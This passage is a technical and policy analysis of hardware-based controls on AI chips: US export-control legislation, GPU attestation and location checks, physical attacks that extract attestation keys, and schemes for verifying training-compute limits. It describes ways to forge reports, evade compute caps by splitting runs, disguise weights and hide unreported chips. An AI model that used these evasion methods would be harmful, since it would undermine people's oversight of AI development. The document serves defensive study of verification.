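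Neither side has conclusive evidence of how buyers would react. The effect will probably depend on how intrusive the rule is and how good the competing chips are. China matters less to this argument because Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue there, though Eastland reports that Nvidia's less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion there in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

Huizenga's text includes a way out if the industry turns out to be right. Commerce must compare foreign chips with American ones every year and can waive the act's requirements, but only if it finds all of the following:

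- the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness;
- they are inconsistent with national security;
- Commerce's other export-control powers have not dealt adequately with the supply of foreign chips outside the act.

It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis, so companies could not count on a waiver just because they had lost some orders.

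The security researcher Rohlf (2024) argues that controls give "no protection at all" unless every sufficiently powerful GPU has them, because an adversary will take the easiest route to computing power. Rohlf also noted that China had signalled plans to start at least 18 semiconductor projects in 2024. The argument is sound for a global limit on AI training, which one large supply of uncontrolled chips could defeat, but it is too strong for export controls. If smuggling Nvidia's chips becomes harder and China has to use scarcer or slower ones, the controls have still put it at a disadvantage, though this disadvantage will shrink as Chinese chips improve.

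### China's suspicions

China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could act as backdoors, giving the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia denies that they could, according to TRT World. Beijing has also denounced the Chip Security Act and the two other chip bills in the defence package as attempts to turn trade and technology into weapons, The Korea Times reports.

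A signed location reply does not amount to such access, as explained above. But the regulator cannot confirm that the reply is all a GPU sends, because much of Nvidia's firmware is closed. An owner could not prove that the firmware has no hidden function by recording the chip's network traffic or disconnecting it from the internet. A denial from Nvidia would not settle the matter either, because the suspicion is that the American government might compel the company to help.

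China's objection makes little difference for smuggled chips, because the controls are meant to keep those chips out of the country. It matters more for sales that Washington permits. When Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow exports of the H200, analysts doubted that Chinese authorities would let companies buy it, given the heightened scrutiny. The objection is most damaging for a treaty, because a verification system works only if both sides accept its results, and China has already questioned the American chips that would have to produce them. This favours the jointly designed equipment and external monitors discussed earlier over a check that Nvidia alone controls.

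Other governments may also object if owners send data abroad about their equipment. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce must explain how the rules would work in countries with data-localisation or privacy laws, and be flexible where those laws require a new approach.

### Power over the owner

Rohlf compares hardware controls on AI to digital rights management (DRM), which publishers use to restrict how people copy films and music. Both rely on remote attestation and tamper detection, and both let someone other than the owner decide what the device may do. Rohlf adds that Intel has already tried enabling or disabling hardware functions remotely in commercial products.

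A licensing scheme could give a regulator very broad power, because it could refuse licences to an ally during a trade dispute as well as to smugglers. Requiring signatures from several states would make such abuse harder, but the Chip Security Act does not require them. The Commerce Department would write the rules after consulting other departments and the public. Chips inside the United States are exempt, so the burden would fall on foreign sites.

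A location check gives the authority information, possibly a lot of it, but not control. Huizenga's text would let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and demand the necessary details from anyone involved in designing, selling or distributing it. Rehman wants this record to be compulsory because it could help with enforcement now and with verifying a treaty later. But a foreign intelligence service that obtained the record would learn where much of the world's AI computing power was. A narrower system could give the regulator only each chip's pass or fail result, and keep the details elsewhere until a check failed.

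### Rules that age faster than silicon

Regulators often use the number of operations in a training run as a rough measure of what the resulting model can do. Rohlf dislikes the measure but accepts that the field has not agreed on a better one. If a manufacturer built today's threshold into a chip's circuits, the chip would keep enforcing it even after researchers found ways to train equally capable models with less computation.

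A rule in software is easier to change but also easier to attack. Rohlf expects a state to extract the firmware, search it for bugs, and try to steal the source code from the engineers who wrote it. A fix may not help, since the adversary has the chip and can refuse to install it. A pure hardware control would be harder to defeat, but it would cost more per chip and take up space that could hold more computing cores. The space may not matter much for circuits as small as Petrie's embedded off-switches.

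Rohlf concludes that the implementation must be "near perfect" to have long-term value. CNAS had pointed to Apple's Secure Enclave, the protected processor in iPhones, as evidence that companies can build such hardware well. Rohlf accepts that the Secure Enclave has largely held up, but expects a state trying to defeat an export control to spend far more than anyone has spent on unlocking iPhones. Near perfection is too high a standard for a check that only has to deter smugglers, who may give up when costs rise, but it is closer to the right standard for a chip that must enforce a treaty against its owner for years without inspections.

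A location check avoids much of the ageing problem because the chip does not need to store the rule. The regulator decides which countries are acceptable and can change the list without modifying the chip. Huizenga's text likewise leaves the list of covered chips to Commerce, which must update it routinely. Only the keys and security circuits inside the chip would be hard to change.

Rehman complains that the act itself will be out of date. The May 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days to require the first mechanisms, and the current text gives it a year. Rehman suspects that industry pressure caused the delay and wants Commerce to move well ahead of the legal deadlines. Commerce would then have to rely on the hardware in today's chips. The act doesn't direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes, so the first checks will probably use the keys and firmware that Nvidia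 designed for confidential computing.

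## Can the chip's owner defeat attestation?

People who would rely on today's chips and people who want new hardware disagree first about whether the chip's owner can defeat attestation. The published terms of Intel, AMD and Nvidia do not cover most of what an owner with physical access and plenty of time could do.

### What the vendors leave out

Intel's 2021 white paper on TDX claims some defence against "limited forms" of physical attack on memory, including cold-boot attacks, in which someone reads the data left in memory chips after switching the machine off. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that memory encryption deals with passive attacks such as cold boot, but that Intel and AMD both exclude attacks using devices that tap or alter the memory traffic of a running server.

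AMD's security bulletins show that customers can't count on a fix for an attack that requires physical access. AMD released fixes after researchers found that malicious host software could corrupt a confidential virtual machine, according to *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*. But when researchers reported an attack that required access to the motherboard, AMD planned no fix because its threat model did not cover the attack, according to *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. The company has made at least one exception. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists patches from December 2025 for a flaw that also needed physical access, which AMD fixed as an extra precaution.

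Nertney and Mandakolathur promise protection against devices in the main-memory wiring, but that protection depends on AMD's or Intel's encryption, and neither company promises to stop such devices. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, a 2026 guide to running proprietary models on other people's machines, is more cautious and says that confidential computing does not cover side channels or physical attacks.

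That exclusion matters because Nvidia's *Confidential Computing for AI* markets the product to developers who want to put frontier models on infrastructure that is "untrusted from the model owners point of view". A developer who relies on it to protect weights in a client's building still has to trust the client not to attack the server physically.

### The 2025 attacks and the vendors' reply

In 2025, academic researchers with physical access and cheap equipment undermined the TEEs in Intel and AMD server processors with attacks named WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. TEE.fail also undermined the attestation of Nvidia GPUs, because GPU attestation depends on the processor's.

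In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report that their equipment cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had suggested about $170,000. They forged processor reports using a key from a machine that Intel's attestation system rated as fully up to date. They also ran GPU workloads without TEE protection while passing Nvidia's attestation check.

The vendors kept their position. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, and Intel confirmed in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks remained out of scope. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not fix the memory encryption in existing processors.

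The cryptographer Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), an Ars Technica article reposted by Wombatech, found more than a dozen organisations whose assurances about TEEs were confusing, misleading or false. The vendors had published their exclusions before the attacks, so they broke no formal promise. The larger failure was that other companies sold services on the assumption that the hardware made the operator's honesty irrelevant.

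Some flaws don't require physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports a 2026 attack on SEV-SNP that let malicious host software read protected memory and forge attestation reports. Vendors treat attacks from host software as in scope, and once an update fixes such a flaw, verifiers can refuse reports from older firmware. That remedy isn't available for a physical weakness that the vendor can't patch.

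### Why one leaked key matters to everyone

A verifier relies only on a signature and its certificates to authenticate a report. Someone who copies a signing key out of one processor can therefore sign reports for virtual machines that don't exist, even when that processor is switched off, and can include whatever measurements the verifier will accept.

A thief can use an extracted attestation key against every verifier that accepts it, including those whose own servers nobody has touched. Suppose a key broker releases the decryption key for a model's weights to any genuine Intel machine running approved software. A thief could buy one second-hand server, extract its attestation key and request the decryption key from anywhere. The broker would encrypt the decryption key for what looked like a protected virtual machine, and the thief would recover it on an ordinary computer.

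The more chips a verifier accepts, the more likely it is that at least one will leak its key. If each of N chips has a small, independent chance q of leaking its key, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. If q is one in a million, that chance is 95 per cent for a verifier that accepts three million chips and about 0.1 per cent for one that accepts only 1,000 named chips. Real leaks would not be random, since attackers choose which chips to open, but the comparison shows why several of the defences below rely on lists of approved chips.

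An owner under inspection depends even less on luck than a thief does when extracting a key, because the owner already has thousands of chips and can practise on some of them. The owner would also use the key to forge attestation reports that show nothing wrong, rather than to obtain a secret.

### Tying the GPU's report to its machine

A GPU's signed report does not prove which server the GPU is in. A processor report and a GPU report with the same nonce are both recent, but they may come from different machines, because an attacker can relay the nonce to a GPU elsewhere. Chuang and colleagues did the equivalent by presenting another computer's GPU report as their own.

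Normally, the driver inside the confidential virtual machine provides the missing link, and the processor's report attests to the driver. *C8s* (2026), a design for running groups of confidential servers, therefore calls the processor the "attestation trust anchor". Its verifier checks the GPU's evidence as part of a combined report for the whole server.

Checking two reports together is weaker than binding them. To bind them, the virtual machine can use the field of the processor's report that is free for its own data, which is 64 bytes long on Intel TDX. It could fill this field with

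D = Hash(nonce ‖ virtual machine's public key ‖ GPU's identity ‖ GPU's session key),

where ‖ again joins the items end to end. The verifier recomputes D from the GPU's report and the session details. If someone has swapped in a GPU report from elsewhere, the two values differ and the check fails.

This works against an operator who controls the host's software but not the processor's key. Someone with a stolen processor key can sign any value of D. Blackwell is due to get hardware authentication between the processor and the GPU through TDISP and IDE, but this has the same weakness for a remote verifier, who learns about the authenticated link only through the processor's report.

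A verifier can reduce the problem by keeping an inventory that pairs each GPU's identity with that of the processor in the same server, and rejecting any other pair. An attacker would then need the key of that particular server. But an owner can get that key, since the server is in the owner's building.

The GPU's own signature may still be trustworthy. TEE.fail did not depend on stealing a GPU's key, so a GPU report can still be good evidence that a particular genuine GPU exists and is running Nvidia's firmware. A delay-based location check that uses only the GPU's key would also remain sound. But any conclusion about the software that controls the GPU is no more reliable than the processor's report.

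### What revocation can and cannot repair

Once a manufacturer knows that a key has leaked, it can revoke the key's certificate. Intel's *DCAP ECDSA Orientation* describes a service that publishes certificates for Intel processors' keys and lists of revoked certificates. Verifiers that check the current list will reject new reports signed with the stolen key. Revocation is adequate for a single theft that someone notices quickly.

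A copied key leaves no trace on the verifier's side, so the theft may go unnoticed for years. A verifier could look for signs such as one chip appearing to answer from two distant places at once, but a careful thief would use the key sparingly. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's user forum, Elod points out that someone could extract a key months or years before a buyer installs the processor. This risk is greatest for buyers of second-hand servers.

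Revocation also can't recover weights that a broker has already released. Unless investigators can establish when the key was stolen, the verifier has to doubt every earlier report signed with it, including the genuine ones.

Revocation also doesn't remove the weakness that exposed the key. If the manufacturer issued a new key to the same processor, the owner could extract that one too. Chuang and colleagues found that nearly all server TEEs on sale were affected, so revoking every vulnerable chip would leave customers with almost no server TEEs to use. A state that had extracted keys from 50 of its own servers could use one key until an inspector revoked it, then switch to the next.

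A factory reset gives an Intel machine a new platform identity, and *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) recommends one whenever a machine gets a new owner. The manufacturer should still revoke the old key, because the reset does not erase a copy of the key that someone made earlier.

### Better memory encryption

The most direct fix is to change how processors encrypt memory. Server processors now use deterministic encryption, in which the key, the memory address and the data determine the encrypted result. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the result is the same both times, and an observer who sees the repeat learns something about the data.

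A stronger design adds freshness and integrity. The processor keeps a counter v for each block of memory and increments it at every write, so that C = E(K, a, v, P) changes even when the data do not. It also stores a tag, T = MAC(K′, a, v, C), where K′ is a second key. As with AES-GCM, the tag exposes any change to the data. The counter exposes an old block put back with its old tag, unless the attacker can also restore the old counter. The processor therefore has to keep the counters on the chip or protect them with a tree of further tags whose root stays on the chip.

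These protections take up memory and time. With an 8-byte counter for every 64-byte block, one terabyte of memory would need 125 gigabytes for the counters alone, and each read might require several more reads to check the counters. Intel's early SGX for desktop computers varied its encryption at every write but protected at most 512 megabytes. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up these protections to reach about a terabyte on servers.

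Intel also offers a partial version. One of the three schemes in its memory encryption paper adds a 29-bit integrity value, which a random guess would match about once in 537 million attempts. This value exposes altered data, but on its own it does not hide repeated data or detect an old block that an attacker has put back with its old integrity value.

Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix. Such a fix would help only buyers of new processors. It would block the cheapest known physical attacks, but an owner could still attack the chip itself.

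### Proof that a machine is in a guarded building

If the hardware can't withstand someone who opens the server, a verifier can at least ask whether the server is somewhere that strangers can't reach. Standard attestation provides no evidence of this. Rezabek and colleagues designed a protocol, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), that produces what they call a Proof of Cloud. It adds the cloud company as a second root of trust beside the processor's manufacturer. In its stronger version, for a customer who rents a whole server, it works roughly like this:

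1. The cloud company certifies the TPM in each of its servers, which amounts to a statement that the server is in one of its data centres.
2. When the server starts, the TPM records measurements of the host's software, including a virtual TPM that will serve the confidential virtual machine. The virtual TPM's signing key works only if those measurements are correct.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in its processor report.
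4. The verifier sends a nonce and receives a report from the processor and another from the virtual TPM.
5. It checks one chain of certificates up to Intel and the other up to the cloud company. It also checks that the measurements that appear in both reports agree.

If an attacker runs the virtual machine at home and borrows a TPM report from a real data centre, the keys or the measurements should not match. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX and gave a formal proof that it resists this attack. AMD's SEV-SNP doesn't yet record measurements after launch in the way the protocol needs. In the simpler version, where the cloud company runs the virtual TPM, the link depends more on the company operating honestly than on hardware.

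However, the proof assumes that nobody can forge the processor's signature. It does not cover an attacker who has a stolen processor key, and TEE.fail showed that attackers can obtain such keys. DCEA therefore needs an additional safeguard against this attacker, such as a list of the processors that the cloud company owns.

Sakurai's proposal, TEE Anchor, starts from that list. Every server processor with a TEE has a unique chip ID, which appears in its attestation report or in the manufacturer's certificate for its key. The organisation that runs the server signs a certificate for each chip ID. A verifier first carries out normal attestation, then checks that the organisation has certified the chip ID in the verified evidence.

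This stops attackers from using a key stolen from an outsider's machine, because the manufacturer's certificate links the key to a chip ID that the organisation never approved. The organisation can also revoke its own certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD. Each operation in Sakurai's prototype took roughly 5 to 8 milliseconds. For comparison, Sakurai cites about 550 milliseconds for a report from a physical TPM in DCEA and 300 for one from a virtual TPM.

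Sakurai compares TEE Anchor with several schemes that vouch for a machine's owner or location:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Hardware | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | AMD SEV-SNP | In principle only for cloud companies |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) | The owner, or someone acting for it | Intel SGX and TDX | No separate revocation of single endorsements, which last five years by default |
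| DCEA | A cloud company, through a TPM | Prototype on Intel TDX | Assumes that nobody has stolen a processor key |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm TEEs (Arm tested only in emulation) | Depends entirely on the organisation's guards |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Machines in a shared registry | Registration is slow and costly |

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which is separate from DCEA despite the name, keeps a signed public registry linking chip IDs to physical locations. Its members may visit a site to see a machine in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags. TEE Anchor is much cheaper, but the alliance's method is a better model for parties that don't trust each other, because no member can add a machine to the registry alone.

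All these schemes attest the main processor, so a verifier would still need to bind the GPU to it. They also fail if someone steals the key before the organisation endorses the chip. Sakurai suggests a factory reset when the organisation installs the machine.

An approved list also doesn't protect secrets inside a machine that an attacker can reach. Meta told Ars Technica that WhatsApp's servers have added protections that would stop TEE.fail attackers from impersonating them, but it did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from an AMD TEE.

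### Sealed enclosures and the FIPS 140-3 levels

HSM makers expected attackers to get hold of the device, so products such as IBM's 4758 have enclosures that erase the keys when they detect tampering. As the reader Rob Stubbs commented under Schneier's post, protecting a whole system against every physical threat would need mechanisms like those in HSMs.

FIPS 140-3, the current US standard for cryptographic products, has four levels of physical protection:

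| Level | Physical protection required |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts, with no special defence |
| 2 | Signs of tampering, such as seals or coatings that show damage |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating, and erasure of keys when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | A complete protective envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys, plus protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

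A buyer therefore learns little from "FIPS validated" about how well a product resists attack by its owner unless the seller also states the level. A Level 1 product may have excellent cryptography and no physical defence. A certificate also covers only the cryptographic module, which can be a small part of a GPU, so the memory holding the weights may not have the same protection.

Even Level 4 does not guarantee protection against a state. FIPS testing mostly confirms that a product has the required features, while testers in the Common Criteria's vulnerability analysis search for ways to defeat it. Under both schemes, testers have far less to spend than a government might to win a treaty dispute.

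An HSM is also easier to protect than an accelerator. It holds a few keys, has a narrow connection to the outside and uses little power, so its enclosure doesn't have FlexHEG's cooling problem.

### When the operator is the suspect

Supporters of today's TEEs reply that all of the 2025 attacks require physical access to the machine, and that large data centres have fences, guards, cameras and records of who touched which rack. Rezabek and colleagues add that a cloud company caught attacking its customers' servers would probably lose far more in reputation and future sales than it could gain.

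This is a good reply against outside thieves. An approved list prevents someone who wants a developer's weights from using a server at home, so they have to get into the building or recruit an insider. Some risk remains. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers thought rogue cloud employees, technicians, law enforcement or suppliers of memory modules might carry out such attacks. A developer with especially valuable weights might therefore want two people present for every repair, and inspections of replacement parts. A cooperative cloud company can take these ordinary precautions.

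Physical security doesn't protect attestation when the operator is the suspect, because the guards work for the operator. TEE Anchor's certificate would then be the suspect's own claim that its machines are safe from physical attack. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's machines, and DCEA assumes the cloud company won't tamper with its hardware. Strong physical security may even help a dishonest operator by keeping inspectors out while engineers work on the servers.

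Reputation is also a weaker restraint on a government, which could order a private cloud company to cooperate and forbid it to tell anyone.

Inspectors could take over the role of the organisation in TEE Anchor. They would visit each data centre, record the chip IDs, reset the processors and sign the certificates themselves. But the owner would regain physical access as soon as the inspectors left, so they would also need seals, cameras or a permanent presence. That would bring the scheme close to the purpose-built equipment described earlier. Alternatively, the owner could put the chips in a neutral country, in a building that neither it nor its rivals control. The host would then be separate from the suspect again, and schemes designed for the cloud would regain much of their value. However, the owner would have to accept that a foreign host could switch off the chips.

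Whether the owner of an exported chip can defeat attestation depends on what the regulator is checking. An owner who can forge processor reports can lie about the software on a server. But that forgery doesn't produce a valid signature from a particular GPU, so it would not by itself defeat a check of that GPU's identity or rough location. The 2025 results therefore weaken the case for location checks on exported chips less than they weaken the case for using TEEs to police a treaty.

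The table gives an overall judgement for each adversary, assuming up-to-date firmware and a verifier that checks both reports:

| Adversary | Assurance from today's GPU TEEs | What would improve it most |
|---|---|---|
| Network intruder or another tenant | Good, and within the vendors' threat models | Prompt updates |
| Cloud administrator using only software | Moderate, because researchers still find flaws | Refusing old firmware; binding the two reports |
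| Thief or technician with physical access | Weak at the server itself, moderate in a well-guarded building | Lists of approved chips; supervised repairs |
| The cloud company itself | Weak technically, and dependent on the company's reputation | An independent party controlling physical access |
| Client hosting a developer's model | Weak, since the client can open the server | A tamper-responsive enclosure, or keeping the weights off the site |
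| Smuggler or owner of exported chips | Moderate for a GPU's identity and rough location, weak for the software it runs | Surprise inspections; a registry of chips |
| State under treaty inspection | Very weak on its own | Jointly designed enclosures, outside monitors and regular inspections |

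## What can attestation show about a training run?

Suppose that nobody has stolen a key, so every signed report really comes from the chip it names. A verifier who wants to enforce a limit on training still has a long way to go from "this chip started with this firmware" to "this developer did no forbidden training". The claims in between get steadily harder to prove:

| Claim | Extra evidence needed | Do today's GPUs supply it? |
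|---|---|---|
| This is a genuine chip | A signature from its factory key | Yes, on Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs |
| It runs known firmware | Signed measurements and reference values | Yes, as of the last start-up |
| It was in this region | Timed replies to trusted servers | Partly, because someone else has to do the timing |
| It loaded this program | Hashes of the virtual machine and the application | No, but the server's processor can, with extra software |
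| This program trained this model on this data | Hashes of the data, settings and finished model | Only in research prototypes, on one GPU |
| The run used this much computation | A signed meter, or a full record of the work | No |
| The developer used no other chips | An inventory of chips and a search for hidden ones | No, and no chip could |

### From a genuine chip to a known program

Timing measurements can provide weaker evidence of what a GPU is when it lacks attestation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* describes a program that times how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different regions of its memory. The program found that cores fall into two groups on an H200 but are not divided on a V100. On a B200, it detected a 30-cycle delay between the two pieces of silicon in the package. The timing pattern also distinguished two Blackwell cards, but they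 were different models, so this test did not establish that the method can tell two B200s apart. The method provides no evidence about firmware.

The processor's launch measurement may not identify the training program, because it covers only the confidential virtual machine's initial contents and the program may load later. *EnclaveX* (2026) adds a module to the virtual machine's operating system that hashes the machine-learning application as it runs and produces a signed statement. The processor attests to the operating system in the usual way, so a verifier who accepts the operating system can also accept the module's hash. As with firmware, that hash is only "an identity, not a behavioural assertion", as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's confidential virtual machines, puts it.

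### PAL\*M: tying a model to its data

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe what they call the first framework for attesting properties of large generative models. Their software runs in a confidential virtual machine with a GPU in CC mode. For each operation, it hashes the inputs and outputs and has the processor sign the hashes:

| Operation | What the signed hashes tie together |
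|---|---|
| Preprocessing | The raw dataset and the processed one |
| Dataset statistics | A dataset and a fact about it, such as the distribution of word lengths |
| Training | The dataset, model design, settings, tokenizer (which splits text into pieces) and finished model |
| Fine-tuning or compression | The original model, the settings, any extra data and the new model |
| Evaluation | The model, tokenizer, test data and score |
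| Use | The model, tokenizer, question and answer, plus the earlier conversation in a chat |

The verifier doesn't need to see the data or the model. But a trusted authority has to supply reference values, such as the hash of an approved dataset. For a training run, the process works like this:

1. Someone requests the operation and supplies a challenge, normally based on a timestamp because the eventual verifier may not be present.
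2. The virtual machine loads the inputs and hashes them as it uses them.
3. It trains the model on the GPU, hashes the result and obtains a GPU report.
4. It puts the operation's name, the challenge and the hashes in the part of the processor's report that is free for its own data, and Intel's software signs the report.
5. The verifier checks the signature, the virtual machine's measurement and the GPU's report, then compares the hashes with the reference values.

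Reports can form a chain because the output of one operation is the input of the next. Suppose preprocessing turns dataset D into D′, training on D′ produces model M, and an evaluation gives M a score. The verifier checks that the hash of D′ is the same in the first two reports and that the hash of M is the same in the last two. If the developer evaluated a different, safer model, the second comparison would fail.

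Large datasets complicate this because they don't fit in protected memory. They stay on a disk that the host controls, and the host could change a record after the software had hashed it. The software therefore hashes each record at the moment it reads it. Training usually reads records in random order, though, and an ordinary running hash depends on the order. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash instead:

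H = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n) mod q,

where dᵢ is record i, h is a hash function and q is a large prime number. A product is the same in any order, so the random order doesn't matter. Including the record's number exposes a host that returns record 7 when the program asks for record 3. The method requires the program to read every record exactly once. For programs that read only part of a dataset, the researchers suggest a tree of hashes.

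They tested the system on a server with one H100 and an Intel processor with TDX. They trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on a collection of novels, and fine-tuned and evaluated three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the extra time compared with the same work on the same protected server without the hashing, so it leaves out the cost of confidential computing itself:

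| Operation | Dataset in protected memory | Dataset read from disk |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing a small dataset | 0.4% | 60% |
| Training GPT-2 | 0.01% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Evaluating Llama 3.1 8B on a multiple-choice test | 2.6% | 13% |

Hashing a record from disk took about 2.4 milliseconds regardless of what the program did with it next. This added 60 per cent to the time for preprocessing, which took only 4 milliseconds per record, but proportionally much less to training GPT-2, which took 43. The percentages published by Chantasantitam and colleagues are lower, for instance 38 for preprocessing, because they divide the extra time by the new total instead of the original time. Attesting a single answer from Llama increased the time from 15 seconds to 43, mostly because the software had to hash the whole model. Over a session of 50 prompts, the extra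 time was 13 per cent.

Scale is a bigger obstacle for training than overhead, because the design assumes that a model fits in one GPU's memory, while a frontier run uses thousands of GPUs. Each server could hash its own share of the data, and the verifier could combine the hashes, but the researchers leave proofs of distributed training to future work because some servers might be corrupted. They also exclude side channels, denial of service and physical attacks, including swapping one GPU for another. They checked the protocol with a formal verification tool, but only under these assumptions.

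Older GPUs have no TEE, so they cannot be used in such a scheme. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) keeps the model and its updates in a TEE on the main processor, sends the gradient calculations to an ordinary GPU, and repeats a random sample of them to catch errors. The method was designed for differentially private training, which adds noise to protect people's data.

### WarpGuard: what ran, and not only what was loaded

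A program with the right hash can still go wrong as it runs. An attacker might exploit a bug to make it jump to code that it should not execute at that point. Control-flow attestation records the path that a program takes through its own code, so that a verifier can compare it with the permitted paths. Researchers had developed this for ordinary processors, and Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *WarpGuard*, extended it to programs that run partly on a GPU. Most of the team work at Nvidia. Their design has five steps:

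1. The verifier analyses a trusted copy of the program and maps every permitted path, both in the processor's code and in each kernel, the kind of program that the processor sends to the GPU.
2. For each place where the processor's code launches a kernel, the verifier lists the permitted kernels and launch settings, such as the number of threads.
3. As the program runs, added instructions record each block of code that it executes. GPU threads run in groups of 32, called warps, which normally execute the same instruction together, so one record per warp is enough. If the threads in a warp take different branches, each subgroup makes its own record.
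4. At each launch, the software records the kernel's hash, its settings and the place in the processor's code that launched it.
5. The verifier compares all these records with the map and the lists.

The launch records catch attacks that separate checks of the processor and the GPU would miss. In the researchers' example, an attacker makes a robot run a genuine kernel meant for another task instead of the one that detects obstacles. The processor code and the GPU code each follow permitted paths, but the robot can no longer detect obstacles. The team also reproduced a known attack that overwrites a return address in GPU memory, and the verifier detected the illegal jump.

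WarpGuard is far from being able to monitor a frontier training run. The team tested it on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots and similar devices. Full tracing slowed eight AI models by factors of 15.5 to 120, and recording only the functions called slowed them by factors of 1.9 to 6.9. Hardware tracing can keep the slowdown below 5 per cent on ordinary processors, but Nvidia offers no public equivalent on its GPUs. WarpGuard also can't check kernels that a program compiles while it runs, as the popular framework PyTorch sometimes does. The prototype is also incomplete, because it collects the processor's records without checking them and needs a person to inspect the launch records.

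A more basic difficulty is that WarpGuard's threat model assumes the operating system, the GPU driver and the recording software can be trusted. That makes sense when an outsider is attacking a robot, but a dishonest developer would control all three. Running them inside a confidential virtual machine might help, but Lindenmeier and colleagues did not test this. The records also reveal little about the data, because the same training code can follow much the same path on a permitted dataset and a forbidden one. A verifier would still need hashes of the data and the model.

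### A limit of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose a rule forbids any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a former US executive order required developers to report a model. A developer says it trained a model for 90 days and shows valid attestation reports from 10,000 H100s.

If these were the only chips involved, the verifier can calculate the most computation they could have done as C = N × P × t, where N is the number of chips, P is each chip's top speed and t is the time. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. For 10,000 chips running for ninety days, or 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds, C is 7.8 × 10²⁵, so the run must have stayed under the limit. This calculation doesn't require a meter in the chip. But the margin is too thin to cover 8-bit precision, at which the chips run about twice as fast and C rises to 1.6 × 10²⁶. The verifier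 would then need to know how much computation they actually did.

O'Gara and colleagues propose an on-chip meter that counts clock cycles, or some other measure of activity, and signs the count. Nvidia's attestation reports contain no such count, and CC mode disables the GPU's performance counters. The verifier could instead estimate the amount of computation from the sizes of the model and its dataset. Training a standard language model takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Attested hashes could tie that estimate to a particular model and dataset, if methods like PAL\*M worked across thousands of GPUs.

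The estimate covers less than half of what the chips could have done in 90 days. Some of the gap has legitimate causes, because GPUs often wait for data and repeat calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run declared as 10²⁵ operations that actually takes 1.5 × 10²⁵. A dishonest developer could use the same explanations to cover up undeclared work, so the verifier needs a good idea of how efficiently the declared program should run.

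A program's hash may be correct even though the developer's description of the program is false. A program declared as a physics simulation could contain a training routine, or take instructions from a file that looks like data. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could also disguise a model's weights as harmless input or output. They propose that developers declare which parts of memory hold the weights and training data, and that signed system software check the declaration against how the data move. For example, model weights should be involved in the all-reduce exchanges during training. They list making this check work against deliberate disguise as an unsolved problem. Better technical methods would help, as would having people read the source code and repeat samples of the work.

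A developer could split the work into two jobs of 6 × 10²⁵ operations, with the second starting from the weights that the first produced. Each job is under the limit, but the final model has used 1.2 × 10²⁶. A chain of hashes exposes this only if the second job starts from exactly the same weights, because changing even one weight very slightly would give a different hash. A stricter rule could require every job to start either from random weights generated by the measured program or from the output of another reported job. The verifier could then add up the operations across the whole chain. If the jobs ran at different cloud companies, the verifier would also need records from all of them, which depends more on reporting rules than on cryptography.

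A developer could run a forbidden job on a chip it has reported, then delete the job's report. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip keep a protected count of the reports it has produced, so that a deleted report would leave a gap in the numbering. The chip would also have to show that it had never run without the approved firmware, perhaps with a second counter that rises each time it runs without that firmware. Today's GPU reports contain neither count.

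Petrie and colleagues also describe compute accounting, in which a developer shows that its reported jobs add up to the full capacity of its data centres. In the example, the 10,000 GPUs could do another 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations in the remaining 275 days of the year, enough for two forbidden runs. The developer would have to account for that time or prove that the chips were idle. Power meters and inspectors could check such a claim without relying on the chips' own reports.

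### Chips that never report

Valid attestation reports from 10,000 GPUs don't show whether the developer has another 10,000. Cryptography can help if the hidden chips are connected to reporting ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip require a certificate from the others in its cluster, so that an unapproved chip cannot join unnoticed. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could get around limits on cluster size by passing averaged gradients between supposedly separate clusters. If a second data centre never contacts the first, the reporting chips will have no record of it.

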